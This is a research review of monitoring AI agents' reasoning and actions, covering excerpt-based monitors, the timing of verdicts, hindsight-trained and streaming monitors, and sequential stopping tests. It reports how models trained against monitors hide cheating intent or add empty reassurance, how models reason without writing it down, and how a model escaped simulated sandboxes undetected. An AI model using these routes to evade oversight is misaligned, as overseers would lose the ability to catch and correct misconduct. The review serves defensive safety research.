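A monitor can also find the right evidence and then ignore it. In a study by Aether, a research group, GPT-4.1-mini monitored models that had been told to complete a coding task and a hidden side task. It read the reasoning and the code, gave a suspicion score, and quoted at least five passages in support. It often quoted incriminating lines but still gave the trace a very low score.

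The researchers then passed only the coding problem and the quotes to a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini, which produced the score. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless traces. The new method caught 18.2 percentage points more of the subtle side tasks than the next-best monitor, and 0.3 points fewer of the obvious ones. When the stronger GPT-4.1 scored the quotes, the gain on subtle tasks was 38.1 points. GPT-4.1 read only a few excerpts, so using it cost little extra.

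Asking the original monitor to give its quotes before its score made no significant difference, but it had still read everything around them. This suggests that the second reader did better because it hadn't seen the rest of the trace.

The same group later tested the idea more widely, on agents working as personal assistants, doing machine-learning engineering and writing short programs. It compared monitors that saw only actions, only reasoning, both, or selected excerpts. Excerpts worked best in seven of eight combinations of monitor and environment. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the assistant tasks, where reading everything worked best. Monitors that saw only actions were never the best and came last in five of the eight, so the reasoning clearly helped, though it usually helped less when unfiltered.

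The researchers read the transcripts and found that agents were often open about the side task. The monitor treated this openness as a sign that the user had asked for the task, even though its prompt included the user's instructions. Someone who saw only a few excerpts next to the instructions was more likely to notice that the two didn't match.

Longer transcripts probably make the problem worse. Monitors that read only the reasoning caught 61.7% of subtle side tasks when Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran without its extended reasoning mode, but only 20.0% with the mode on. The transcripts without extended reasoning were about a tenth as long. Part of the difference arose because harmless traces looked less suspicious when they were short.

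OpenAI, by contrast, found that models became easier to monitor as they reasoned at greater length. In comparisons with suitable filtering, reasoning models were easier to monitor than the versions that didn't reason at length. These results are compatible with the earlier finding if longer reasoning contains more evidence but some monitors use it badly.

These tests changed how much of the trace the monitor saw, not how long it waited, so they don't show that later text is worse than earlier text. They do show a drawback of waiting, since each extra step of lag gives the monitor more to read. The drawback may be smaller for newer monitors, as filtering helped the weaker ones more. But the traces ran to at most about 40,000 tokens (short pieces of words), and agents now work on much longer tasks.

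Extracting evidence before scoring is therefore a good default for long traces, but the extractor can discard the wrong lines. In the assistant tasks, it sometimes treated the side task as harmless and left out the most suspicious passages. It can also make an innocent agent look guilty. If it quotes step 3 of the honest coding trace but not step 4, the second reader sees the agent planning to cheat but not dropping the idea. The published false-alarm rates probably understate this risk, because the harmless runs had no side task, so the agent had little reason to consider and reject a forbidden option. An operator could require the extractor to include whatever the agent later wrote about each quoted idea.

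### Training that rewards reassurance

So far, the agent has not been writing with the monitor in mind, but training can change that. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them. They trained a coding model that had learned to cheat, and lowered its reward when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed the intention in its reasoning.

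Training against a monitor that rereads earlier steps could push an agent to disown suspicious ideas in later steps. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of traces that contain a suspicious sentence, but only 20% if the agent later disowns the idea. If each flag reduces the reward by one point, disowning the idea raises the average reward by 0.4 points, whether or not the agent means it. An online monitor judges the suspicious sentence before the agent writes the later one, so reassurance can't change its verdict on that step. Training against an online monitor would instead push the agent to leave out the suspicious sentence, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

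The claim that training would produce empty reassurance is inferred from the 2025 finding; the experiment did not test it. The same reward could also lead agents to actually drop bad ideas, since doing so would earn it too. A reward that depends only on the text can't distinguish real rejections from empty ones. A developer would have to check whether agents that reject a forbidden option are less likely to carry it out. If they aren't, the monitor should no longer clear a step because of a later rejection.

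Later work supports the basic concern. Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that they made models' reasoning less useful to monitors in three ways, one of which was training against a monitor. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. A monitor that also checks the agent's actions doesn't have to rely on reassuring reasoning alone.

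The problem seems to come from putting pressure on the reasoning, not from reinforcement learning in general. In OpenAI's earlier tests, larger reinforcement-learning runs did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. The most direct remedy is therefore to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward. OpenAI's work on detecting misconduct includes a distinct effort to monitor agents without giving them a reason to hide.

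Verdicts can still influence training indirectly. If a developer trains several versions of a model and keeps the one whose traces its monitor flags least, it is selecting for traces that pass the monitor. The same happens when it removes flagged traces from the text used to train the next model. If the developer kept one monitor whose verdicts never affect these choices, it could use that monitor to notice when the others have become too lenient.

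Bakker and Anwar propose a training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's own output, which measures how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. A reassuring sentence that appears equally often before honest and dishonest answers would earn no reward. The method needs neither a monitor nor labels, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three of the models they had made harder to monitor, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models they had not altered. It only partly addresses empty excuses, because reasoning can predict an action without revealing the motive for it.

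### Whether later reasoning will stay informative

Waiting for more reasoning helps only if models keep writing down the reasoning that matters, and the evidence from late 2026 is discouraging. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) had described how the foundations of AI oversight could erode. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that the Institute's tests of new models showed this erosion happening.

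The largest reported change is in what models can do without writing anything down. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Many decisions to misbehave need much less thought than that. For example, a programmer can notice in seconds that two dates could be special-cased. The result makes it less safe to assume that a model has to write out its plans, although skill at mathematics isn't the same as skill at planning misconduct.

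OpenAI found in November that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately. Developers train base models to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link and asks all frontier laboratories to publish their own figures. Changes in architecture can further improve this unwritten reasoning. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly before writing the next word and can therefore carry out longer chains of computation internally. This weakens the argument by Korbak and colleagues that long chains must pass through the text.

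Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI still described this reasoning as generally easy to monitor and found that models controlled it poorly. Its November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase this control. In the Institute's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content they were told to omit, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网 notes, the tests don't show how often models omit content without being told to.

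The two-state example shows how misleading later text would affect how much a monitor gains by waiting. After a normal sentence and a suspicious one, the probability that the agent was cheating at step 2 was 0.31, and a second suspicious sentence raised it to 0.66. Suppose a cheating agent's later text reflects its real state only some of the time, and otherwise reads like a benign agent's.

| How often a cheating agent's next sentence reflects its state | Probability after a suspicious sentence | Probability after a normal sentence |
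|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| One time in five | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Never | 0.31 | 0.31 |

By the third row, neither sentence changes the estimate much, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would give the same verdict whatever it read next.

A monitor that reads actions instead of reasoning can fail too. The Institute also told models to try to leave simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the model was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex operations.

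Later reasoning will probably stay useful longest on hard, extended tasks, where models still benefit from writing and find it difficult to control everything they write. It is likely to lose value sooner for quick decisions that need little thought. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming safer while also becoming harder to monitor. If so, there would be less misconduct to find, but operators would also have less evidence that it was rare. A lag that worked well for one model may only delay the verdict on the next, so operators can measure a monitor's accuracy at several lags with each new model to test whether waiting still helps.

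## Training monitors on complete traces to judge partial ones

A monitor can benefit from later evidence without waiting for it if the developer uses that evidence in training. The developer collects finished traces, labels each step using what came after it, and trains a monitor to predict those labels from only that step and the earlier ones. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that could run this way. It reads each new reasoning step together with all the earlier ones while the model is still writing, and can interrupt the model. Training on hindsight labels would change what such a monitor looks for, but it would still judge each step without waiting for later ones.

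### What a prefix can reveal about later steps

Suppose a developer has 1,000 finished traces that all begin like steps 1 to 3 of the coding example, and the agent went on to cheat in 300 of them. The developer labels step 3 with a 1 in those traces and a 0 in the rest. The monitor sees the same text every time, so it has to give one score q to all of them. Its average squared error is

0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q²,

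which is smallest at q = 0.3. Cross-entropy, the more common training objective, has the same best score. With enough data, a monitor trained on hindsight labels therefore learns how probable the label is given the prefix.

In the two-state example, a third sentence changed the estimate for step 2 from 0.31 to either 0.66 or 0.19. If a developer used those two estimates as training labels but showed the monitor only the first two sentences, the monitor would learn to output the weighted average of the labels, which is the original 0.31. Training on smoothed labels can therefore make a poor monitor as good as an ideal filter, but it can't make the monitor better than that.

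That can still be a large improvement, because nobody knows the true probabilities for written reasoning. Suppose agents that name the exact test inputs in their reasoning go on to special-case them 60% of the time, while agents that mention the tests only in general terms do so 5% of the time. A monitor trained on finished traces can learn this difference, which a reader who sees only prefixes cannot discover. It could also learn that an agent that changes folders without checking the result is often in the wrong folder later, and so raise a warning long before the first error message.

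Training can't give a monitor a fact that is not yet settled when the agent writes the step, such as a decision to cheat that the agent makes only at step 5. It also can't give the monitor a fact that is already settled but has left no sign in the prefix.

The score is also a forecast, so an operator shouldn't read it as a finding that the agent has done something wrong. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which trains models to recover from unsafe reasoning, uses labels of this kind. A guard model marks a point in the reasoning as unsafe if continuing from there would probably lead to an unsafe result. By that standard, a step can be unsafe even if it contains nothing false or forbidden. The forecast applies only to agents that behave like those in the training traces, so it may fail for a new version of the agent, especially if the developer penalised flagged reasoning.

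### Labels from one continuation or from many

The simplest hindsight label for a step comes from what happened next in the trace. These labels are easy to collect, because every finished trace provides one for each of its steps, but they are noisy. If an agent succeeds from a given prefix three times in four, the prefix will get a failure label in a quarter of the traces that contain it.

The alternative is to restart the model from the prefix several times and count, as Bachmann and colleagues did to measure a prefix's potential. If 6 of 8 sampled continuations succeed, the step's estimated value is 6/8 = 0.75. The standard error is

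√(0.75 × 0.25 / 8) = 0.15,

so the true value could easily be 0.6 or 0.9. Sixteen continuations would reduce the standard error to 0.11.

The two labels also measure different things. In the honest ending of the coding trace, the actual continuation gives step 3 the label "no cheating". If 2 of 8 sampled continuations cheat, the averaged label is a 25% risk of cheating. A monitor needs the averaged label to decide whether to let the agent continue.

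Averaging over several continuations isn't always worth the extra compute. A monitor already averages over similar prefixes during training, so it may learn as much from eight traces with one label each as from one prefix with eight continuations, and the eight traces cover more situations. Repeated sampling is more useful when the developer wants to know how much a particular step changed the chance of success.

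### From Math-Shepherd to StepWiser

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used sampled continuations to train a process reward model for mathematics. Earlier models of this kind had needed people to label every step. For each step of a solution, a second language model, the completer, wrote eight continuations, and a program checked their final answers. The researchers tried two ways of labelling a step. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, so 6 of 8 gives 0.75. The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches it, so 6 of 8 and 1 of 8 both give 1.

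To check the labels, they annotated 160 steps by hand. With four continuations per step, hard labels from their best completer were right for 86% of the steps. More continuations made the hard labels worse, because a single successful continuation is enough to mark a wrong step as good. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of N continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34% for four continuations, 57% for eight and 81% for sixteen. Soft labels came closer to the human ones as N grew, but the reward model performed about equally well with either kind.

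The trained model then scored 256 solutions to each problem and chose the best. On a set of 500 competition problems, with solutions from one generator, its choices were right 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a majority vote and 45.3% for a model that scored only whole solutions. Using the step scores as rewards in training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the full test set from 28.6% to 33.0%. The gains are modest, and current models solve these problems easily, but the method removed the need for human labels, and later researchers built on it.

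Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, made three changes. First, they trained the solver to divide its own reasoning into coherent chunks, which reduced the average number of steps in a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions from 9.9 to 6.8. Second, they sampled 16 continuations after each chunk and tried labels that depend on whether the chunk improved the solver's chances of success. One such label counts a chunk as good if the ratio of the solver's chance of success after the chunk to its chance before exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. The table shows how this label differs from a hard label in four invented cases.

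| Successes before the chunk | Successes after it | Value after it | Hard label | Ratio label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 0.50 | Good | Good |
| 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 0.56 | Good | Good |
| 12 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 0.25 | Good | Bad |
| 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 | Bad | Bad |

In the third case, the solver probably made a mistake that it can sometimes repair, and only the ratio label detects it. But ratios estimated from small samples are noisy. If the chance of success is exactly 50% both before and after a chunk, a ratio label computed from two independent samples of 16 will still be "bad" about 28% of the time.

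Third, the monitor, which they call a judge, writes out its own reasoning before giving a verdict. It sees the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, but nothing later. Reinforcement learning rewards it whenever its verdict matches the hindsight label.

Xiong and colleagues tested the judge on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. The score combines accuracy on solutions with right and wrong final answers. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9 and a plain classifier trained on the same labels scored 39.7, so the gain came from the judge's reasoning and training method. The choice of label also mattered, but mainly for the judge. The judge scored 53.8 with hard labels, and 60.5 and 61.9 with the two labels that take progress into account. The plain classifier scored between 35.7 and 39.7 with all three.

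The judge also helped while the solver was still writing. When the solver discarded each rejected chunk and tried again, up to five times, its accuracy on the 500 competition problems rose from 73.3% to 79.0%. A judge that sees how solutions turn out only during training can therefore improve final answers by judging each chunk as soon as it is written.

The labels took about 14 days to produce on eight A100 processors. Because labelling takes so much computation, Xiong and colleagues didn't test models that reason at length, whose traces often run to more than 150 steps when split at blank lines. Neither study shows that the method works for misconduct. A program can check a mathematical answer, but recognising cheating usually takes a human or another model. The choice of model to complete the partial traces also matters more for misconduct, because estimating how often an agent would cheat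 requires completions from that agent, whereas any capable model can be used to test whether a solution is still repairable.

### Sampling continuations while the agent works

An operator can also use extra computation to sample continuations during a live run, instead of waiting for the agent to write its later steps. For example, the operator can pause the agent at step 3, run eight copies of it in a sandbox from that point, count how many cheat, and then decide whether to let the original continue.

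Sampling continuations from every step takes a lot of compute. For a trace of 100 steps, running eight continuations from each step to the end would add 39,600 sampled steps to the 100 that the agent writes. Ruling out a rare problem also takes many samples. If an agent would cheat 1% of the time from a given prefix, all eight continuations will be clean 92% of the time. Even if it would cheat 31% of the time, all eight will be clean about one time in twenty. The copies may also behave differently from the original agent if the sandbox can't reproduce the websites, files and people that the agent would encounter.

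A monitor can use less computation by looking ahead only after a first alarm. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for ordinary chatbot responses. A small guard model reads each token. When it flags one, a second model predicts a summary of what will follow, reasons about the whole response, and judges whether it is safe. The system blocks the response only if both models judge it unsafe. For training, GPT-4o wrote predictions from partial responses, and another model removed those that didn't match the real continuation.

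With GPT-4o as the chatbot, the second check reduced the share of harmless requests that the system blocked from 28.7% to 7.2%. The attack success rate barely changed, at 12.0% without the check and 12.5% with it. Because both models must agree before the system blocks anything, the check can cancel a false alarm but can't catch anything the first guard missed. It's unclear how much the prediction itself helped, because the comparison removed both the prediction and the reasoning that followed it. A second model that only reread the flagged text might have cancelled many of the same alarms.

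Another shortcut is to skip the intermediate steps. The method in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) cuts the reasoning short, forces the model to answer, and measures the reward that answer would earn. A model that earns a high reward after very little reasoning on a hard problem may have found a loophole. The method is meant for cases where the written reasoning doesn't mention the loophole, and it was tested on mathematics and code. Because it looks for loopholes the model has already found, it can't predict new ones.

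### How early monitors can judge ordinary responses

The strongest results on early judgement come from chatbot responses to harmful requests. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a "streaming content monitor" on 29,000 prompt-response pairs with a label for every token. A language model first classified each sentence as harmful or benign. A program then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in the harmful sentences as harmful, and everything else as benign.

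The monitor has two parts during training. One scores each token using only the text up to that point, and the other scores the whole response from its last token. The training loss is

L = α × L_tok + (1 − α) × L_hol + β × L_logic,

where L_tok and L_hol penalise mistakes by the token scorer and the whole-response scorer, and α and β set the weights. The third term makes the two agree. If c_hol is the whole-response score and c_tok is the highest token score, then

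L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol × c_tok).

Suppose the whole response scores 0.9 for harm and the highest token score is 0.2. The expression in brackets is then 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. If the highest token score rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. The loss therefore trains the token scorer to give at least one token a high score when the whole response scores high for harm. Li, Sheng and colleagues remove the whole-response scorer after training, so the deployed monitor can score each token without the text that follows it.

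The deployed monitor stops a response once it has flagged k tokens. The threshold k counts only suspicious tokens, not everything written after a given token, so it isn't a lag. In one test, raising k increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced recall from about 99% to 91%.

The table compares this monitor with models trained only on complete responses. The score is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses.

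| Parameters | Trained and tested on complete responses | Trained on complete responses, tested on every prefix | Streaming content monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

The streaming monitor came close to the full-response models or beat them, and on average it stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens. It still has to read a benign response to the end before clearing it.

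Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, seem to contradict the middle column. They trained five guard models on complete responses and tested them on partial ones, scoring how well each guard ranked harmful responses above safe ones. With 30% of the response, the guards reached about 85–95% of their full-response score. The best guard scored about 0.05 with the prompt alone, 0.78 with 30% of the response and 0.885 with all of it.

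Mishra and colleagues scored each prefix length separately, while Li, Sheng and colleagues ran a streaming test, in which the monitor must decide repeatedly whether to stop the response. In that test, the 7-billion-parameter model without special training caught 98% of harmful responses but also stopped 37% of benign ones. It detected harm early, but the repeated decisions gave it too many chances to raise a false alarm.

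In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) found another form of the same problem. They set each monitor's threshold using its highest score at any point in a safe response. A text monitor that distinguished harmful from safe complete responses almost perfectly caught only 57.5% of the harmful ones in this streaming test. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a text monitor designed for partial responses, caught 94.8%, and its median alarm came after 3.4% of the response. A good score on complete responses is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can judge partial ones.

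None of these three studies tested misconduct in reasoning. Chatbots often reveal in their first few words whether they will comply with a harmful request, for example by starting with "Sure" or "I can't help". An agent that discovers a loophole after two hours of honest work gives no such early sign, so we can't assume the 18% figure applies to agents.

### A particle filter for mathematical reasoning

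Early verdicts have so far saved less text in mathematics. *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, by Abbas (ICML 2026), applies filtering methods from estimation theory to a process reward model's step scores, which serve as the observations. Abbas's model assumes that a solver is in one of three hidden modes (normal, insight or backtrack) and that a second hidden quantity changes differently in each mode.

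A particle filter tracks these hidden states with a set of weighted guesses. Here the guesses cover only the modes, and the filter calculates the other quantity exactly for each guess, so it needs fewer guesses for the same accuracy. It doesn't need the right answer at test time.

On a set of school mathematics problems, the filter reached an AUC of 0.850, comparable to strong existing methods. AUC is the probability that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The main gain was in calibration, which measures whether a monitor's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a monitor is 80% confident in each of 100 verdicts and 69 are correct, its calibration error for that group is 0.11. The filter's average calibration error was 0.111, about a third of that of the methods that ranked solutions best (0.305 and 0.311).

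On average, the filter judged whether a solution was correct 12% of steps early, or about one step in a ten-step solution, without losing accuracy. Its better calibration may be more useful than the time saved, since an operator who wants to stop an agent at a 30% risk needs a monitor score of 0.3 to mean a 30% risk. But Abbas tested the filter on mathematical correctness, and the modes of an agent that is hiding something may be quite different.

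### Predicting unsafe answers from unfinished reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, study a problem closer to chain-of-thought monitoring. They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the final response would comply or refuse. To get labels, they cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model respond immediately, and used an automatic judge to classify the response. Each label therefore describes one sampled response from a model made to stop thinking at that point.

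The best monitor in the study was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. On complete 500-token chains of thought from one model, it scored an F1 of 69 for identifying safe responses. GPT-4.1-nano, which read the text, scored 52, and random guessing scored 27. In a smaller test, seven graduate students also did worse than the probe. The text often misled readers because some models called a request illegal and then answered it anyway.

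The researchers then tested how well probes could predict the response at a later point, training a separate probe for each combination of sentences seen and sentences ahead. After 30 to 40 sentences, these probes scored about 50 to 60 when predicting the response 50 sentences ahead. After five sentences or fewer, they scored 35 to 40 for distant predictions. Surprisingly, probes trained only on complete chains of thought did better on partial ones than these specialized probes did. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often settles early on whether to comply. If so, a monitor gains little evidence by waiting for the later reasoning.

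When the same kind of probe predicted the response that followed the full chain of thought, its score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to 75–80 at the end. The researchers judged that it needed about half of the reasoning to be reliable. Much of the signal came from the request itself, since the score started at about 50. An agent's ordinary coding task would provide less of this early signal.

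The advantage of probes over text monitors may not hold in general either. On the ordinary responses that Guan, Chen and Pan tested, specialised text monitors were more accurate than probes, though the probes needed much less computation. Chan and colleagues compared their probe with general-purpose models and a small fine-tuned classifier, which may have been weaker monitors than the specialised ones.

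### Cheating in unfinished code

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. They trained probes on finished turns and applied them to unfinished ones. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B solved programming problems over up to three turns. They told the model it could take shortcuts, because it rarely took them otherwise. In some runs the model could edit the tests, and in others it could change only its solution. A language model labelled 136,900 of the runs using the final files and test results. A simple rule labelled the rest as free of shortcuts, because in those runs the model had failed the visible tests without changing them.

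They compared two hindsight labels. One marked every attempt at a shortcut, and the other marked only attempts that passed the visible tests while failing the hidden ones. If an agent deletes a failing test but another visible test still fails, the first label marks the attempt as a shortcut, while the second groups it with honest work.

On problems with editable tests, probes trained on successful exploits scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at telling attempts from honest runs on the same problem. A score below 0.5 means that they usually rated the honest run as more suspicious. Probes trained on attempts scored between 0.962 and 0.998. Most attempts had failed, so the first set of probes had been trained to treat tampering as innocent. The gap between the two sets was smaller when the agent couldn't edit the tests. A developer who labels steps by how a trace ended can make the same mistake,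 because whether an attempt succeeds may depend on luck.

Without retraining, the main probe reached an AUC of 0.949 after three quarters of the final turn, compared with 0.987 at the end. On problems with read-only tests, it reached only 0.716 after a quarter of the turn. Jiang and colleagues note that these results don't show how long before a shortcut the probe would raise an alarm. By three quarters of the way through, the agent may already have written the offending lines, in which case the probe is recognising a shortcut rather than predicting it. The agent's output in these runs consisted mostly of complete code files, so the results are limited evidence about long written reasoning.

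The right moment to judge may depend on the model. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tracked similar signals through the chains of thought of Falcon, Llama and Qwen models, and found that the timing of the signals differed between models. Its labels were coarser, marking whether a trace came from a version of the model trained to exploit its reward or from a control version.

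Probes can also fail when the task changes. On a different coding benchmark, the main *HackTrace* probe scored 0.634, while another probe trained on the same runs scored 0.917. The second probe had done slightly worse in the original tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have chosen the wrong one. Before relying on a monitor's early judgments, a developer therefore needs finished, labelled traces from the agent and tasks the monitor will be used on.

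## When waiting for more evidence costs more than it gains

When a well-trained monitor reports a 31% probability of cheating, the operator still has to decide whether to stop the run, let it continue, or read another sentence first. Reading on is worthwhile only if the next sentence could change the decision, and if the benefit of a better decision outweighs the harm the agent may do in the meantime.

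### The price of one more sentence

In the two-state example, a normal sentence followed by a suspicious one gave a 0.309 probability that the agent was cheating at step 2. Suppose that stopping a benign run costs 1, perhaps an hour of lost work, and that letting a cheating run continue costs h. Correct decisions cost nothing. With h = 2, the expected costs of deciding now are:

- stop: 0.691 × 1 = 0.69
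- continue: 0.309 × 2 = 0.62

The best immediate choice is therefore to let the agent continue, at a cost of 0.62.

If the monitor waits for sentence 3, the probability becomes 0.66 or 0.19, and the operator stops the run only if the sentence is suspicious. As in the earlier count of 1,000 such traces, this stops 86 benign runs and lets 139 cheating runs through. The cost per trace is

0.086 × 1 + 0.139 × 2 = 0.36.

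This figure assumes that nothing happens during the wait. Let q be the chance that a cheating run does its harm before the monitor has read sentence 3. That harm adds to the cost only in the 170 cheating runs that the operator would otherwise have stopped in time, because the other 139 do their harm anyway. The extra cost is 0.170 × 2 × q = 0.34q, so waiting costs

0.36 + 0.34q,

which is below 0.62 as long as q is below about 0.75.

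The limit is this high because an operator who had to decide now would let the agent continue anyway, so waiting adds no harm. At q = 0.75, only a quarter of the harm is still preventable when the suspicious sentence appears. Stopping then would prevent about 0.663 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.33 of expected harm, but the expected loss from needless stops would be 0.34, so stopping is no longer worthwhile.

Waiting is harder to justify when the potential harm is larger. The operator should stop a run when the expected harm, p × h, exceeds the expected loss from a needless stop, 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1/(1 + h). With h = 10, the threshold is 0.09, and both 0.66 and 0.19 are above it. The operator would stop the run whatever sentence 3 contained, so waiting only adds 3.09q to the expected loss.

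| Harm h | Stop if probability exceeds | Best choice now | Cost of deciding now | Cost of waiting one sentence | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.71 | Continue | 0.12 | 0.12 | No gain at any q |
| 1 | 0.50 | Continue | 0.31 | 0.23 + 0.17q | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.33 | Continue | 0.62 | 0.36 + 0.34q | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | Stop | 0.69 | 0.50 + 0.51q | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.20 | Stop | 0.69 | 0.64 + 0.68q | 0.07 |
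| 10 | 0.09 | Stop | 0.69 | 0.69 + 3.09q | No gain at any q |

When nothing can go wrong during the wait, the gain from waiting for the next sentence is largest at about h = 2.2, where stopping and continuing are equally good choices. The gain disappears when h is below about 0.5 or above about 4.3, because the next sentence can't change the decision.

Waiting for several more sentences can sometimes change a decision that waiting for one can't. With h = 10, four normal sentences in a row would lower the probability to 0.084, just below the threshold. Waiting for all four would save 0.03 on average, but only if the chance of harm during the wait were below about 1.2%.

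The example is simplified. It classes a run as cheating or benign by its state at step 2, although the agent may change course later. It assumes that all the harm happens at once, that q is the same whatever the agent writes, and that stopping the run prevents any harm that hasn't happened yet. It also assumes that the monitor knows the true probabilities and that the risk of harm is the only downside to waiting. In practice, operators would probably find h and q the hardest to estimate. Both depend on what the agent can reach and when, so an operator can lower them by restricting the agent's access.

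### Tests that decide when to stop reading

After every sentence, an operator must choose whether to act or wait for more evidence. Statisticians have studied such repeated decisions since Wald (1945) set out a test for them in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The tester adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios for two hypotheses and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower limit, which means the evidence is strong enough to choose between them.

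Suppose the agent is either cheating throughout or benign throughout. With the probabilities from the two-state example, a suspicious sentence adds log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 to the total, and a normal one adds log(0.4/0.9) = −0.81. For error rates of about 5% in each direction, the limits are roughly +2.94 and −2.94. The monitor can therefore flag the agent after two suspicious sentences at the start, or clear it after four normal ones. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than this one, in either case.

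But an agent may work honestly for an hour and then start to cheat. Quickest change detection deals with this case, where observations follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954. It updates a running total W after each observation:

new W = max(0, old W + log-likelihood ratio).

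The alarm goes off when W reaches a chosen limit. W can't fall below zero, so an agent can't build up credit through good behaviour. Without that floor, twenty normal sentences would bring W to −16.2, and the agent could then write ten suspicious sentences in a row before W reached a limit of 3. With the floor, W reaches that limit after two suspicious sentences.

Albert Shiryaev, Gary Lorden and Moshe Pollak each defined "quickest" differently, as Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection*. The table lists their formulations alongside Wald's.

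| Formulation | What it assumes about the change | What it minimises | Limit on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | One hypothesis holds throughout | Average number of observations | Rates of both kinds of error |
| Shiryaev | The time of the change is random, with a known distribution | Average delay | Probability of an alarm before the change |
| Lorden | The time is unknown | Average delay for the worst change time and the worst preceding observations | Average time to a false alarm |
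| Pollak | The time is unknown | Average delay for the worst change time | Average time to a false alarm |

Shiryaev's solution is close to the cost example. Let p be the probability that the change has already happened, λ the cost of a false alarm, and 1 the cost of each step of delay after the change. The lowest expected cost J then satisfies

J(p) = min{λ(1 − p), p + E[J(p′)]},

where p′ is the probability after the next observation. The first term is the cost of stopping now. The second is the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of deciding again. The best rule is to stop once p passes a fixed threshold.

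Lorden considered the worst case because, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, no rule gives the shortest delay for every possible time of change. He showed that CUSUM comes close to the best worst-case delay when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it achieves it exactly. If the average time to a false alarm must be at least γ observations, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

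log(γ)/D,

where D is the average evidence that each observation provides after the change. In the simple test above, D = 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75. A limit of one false alarm per 100 sentences therefore means a delay of about six sentences, and one per 10,000 means about twelve. Every tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about three sentences of delay.

Real detectors do much worse than the theoretical limit. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how quickly detectors flag that a model has started to make things up. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11–13 tokens on the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third of the total. Most of their advantage over a simple baseline came from better scores for single tokens, and only about a quarter came from adding up evidence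 over time. Schirmer and colleagues likewise found little need for elaborate sequential tests. On mathematical solutions, their simple thresholds flagged errors about halfway through. Monitors based on sequential testing flagged them much later, though some caught more.

Several assumptions behind these methods fail for written reasoning:

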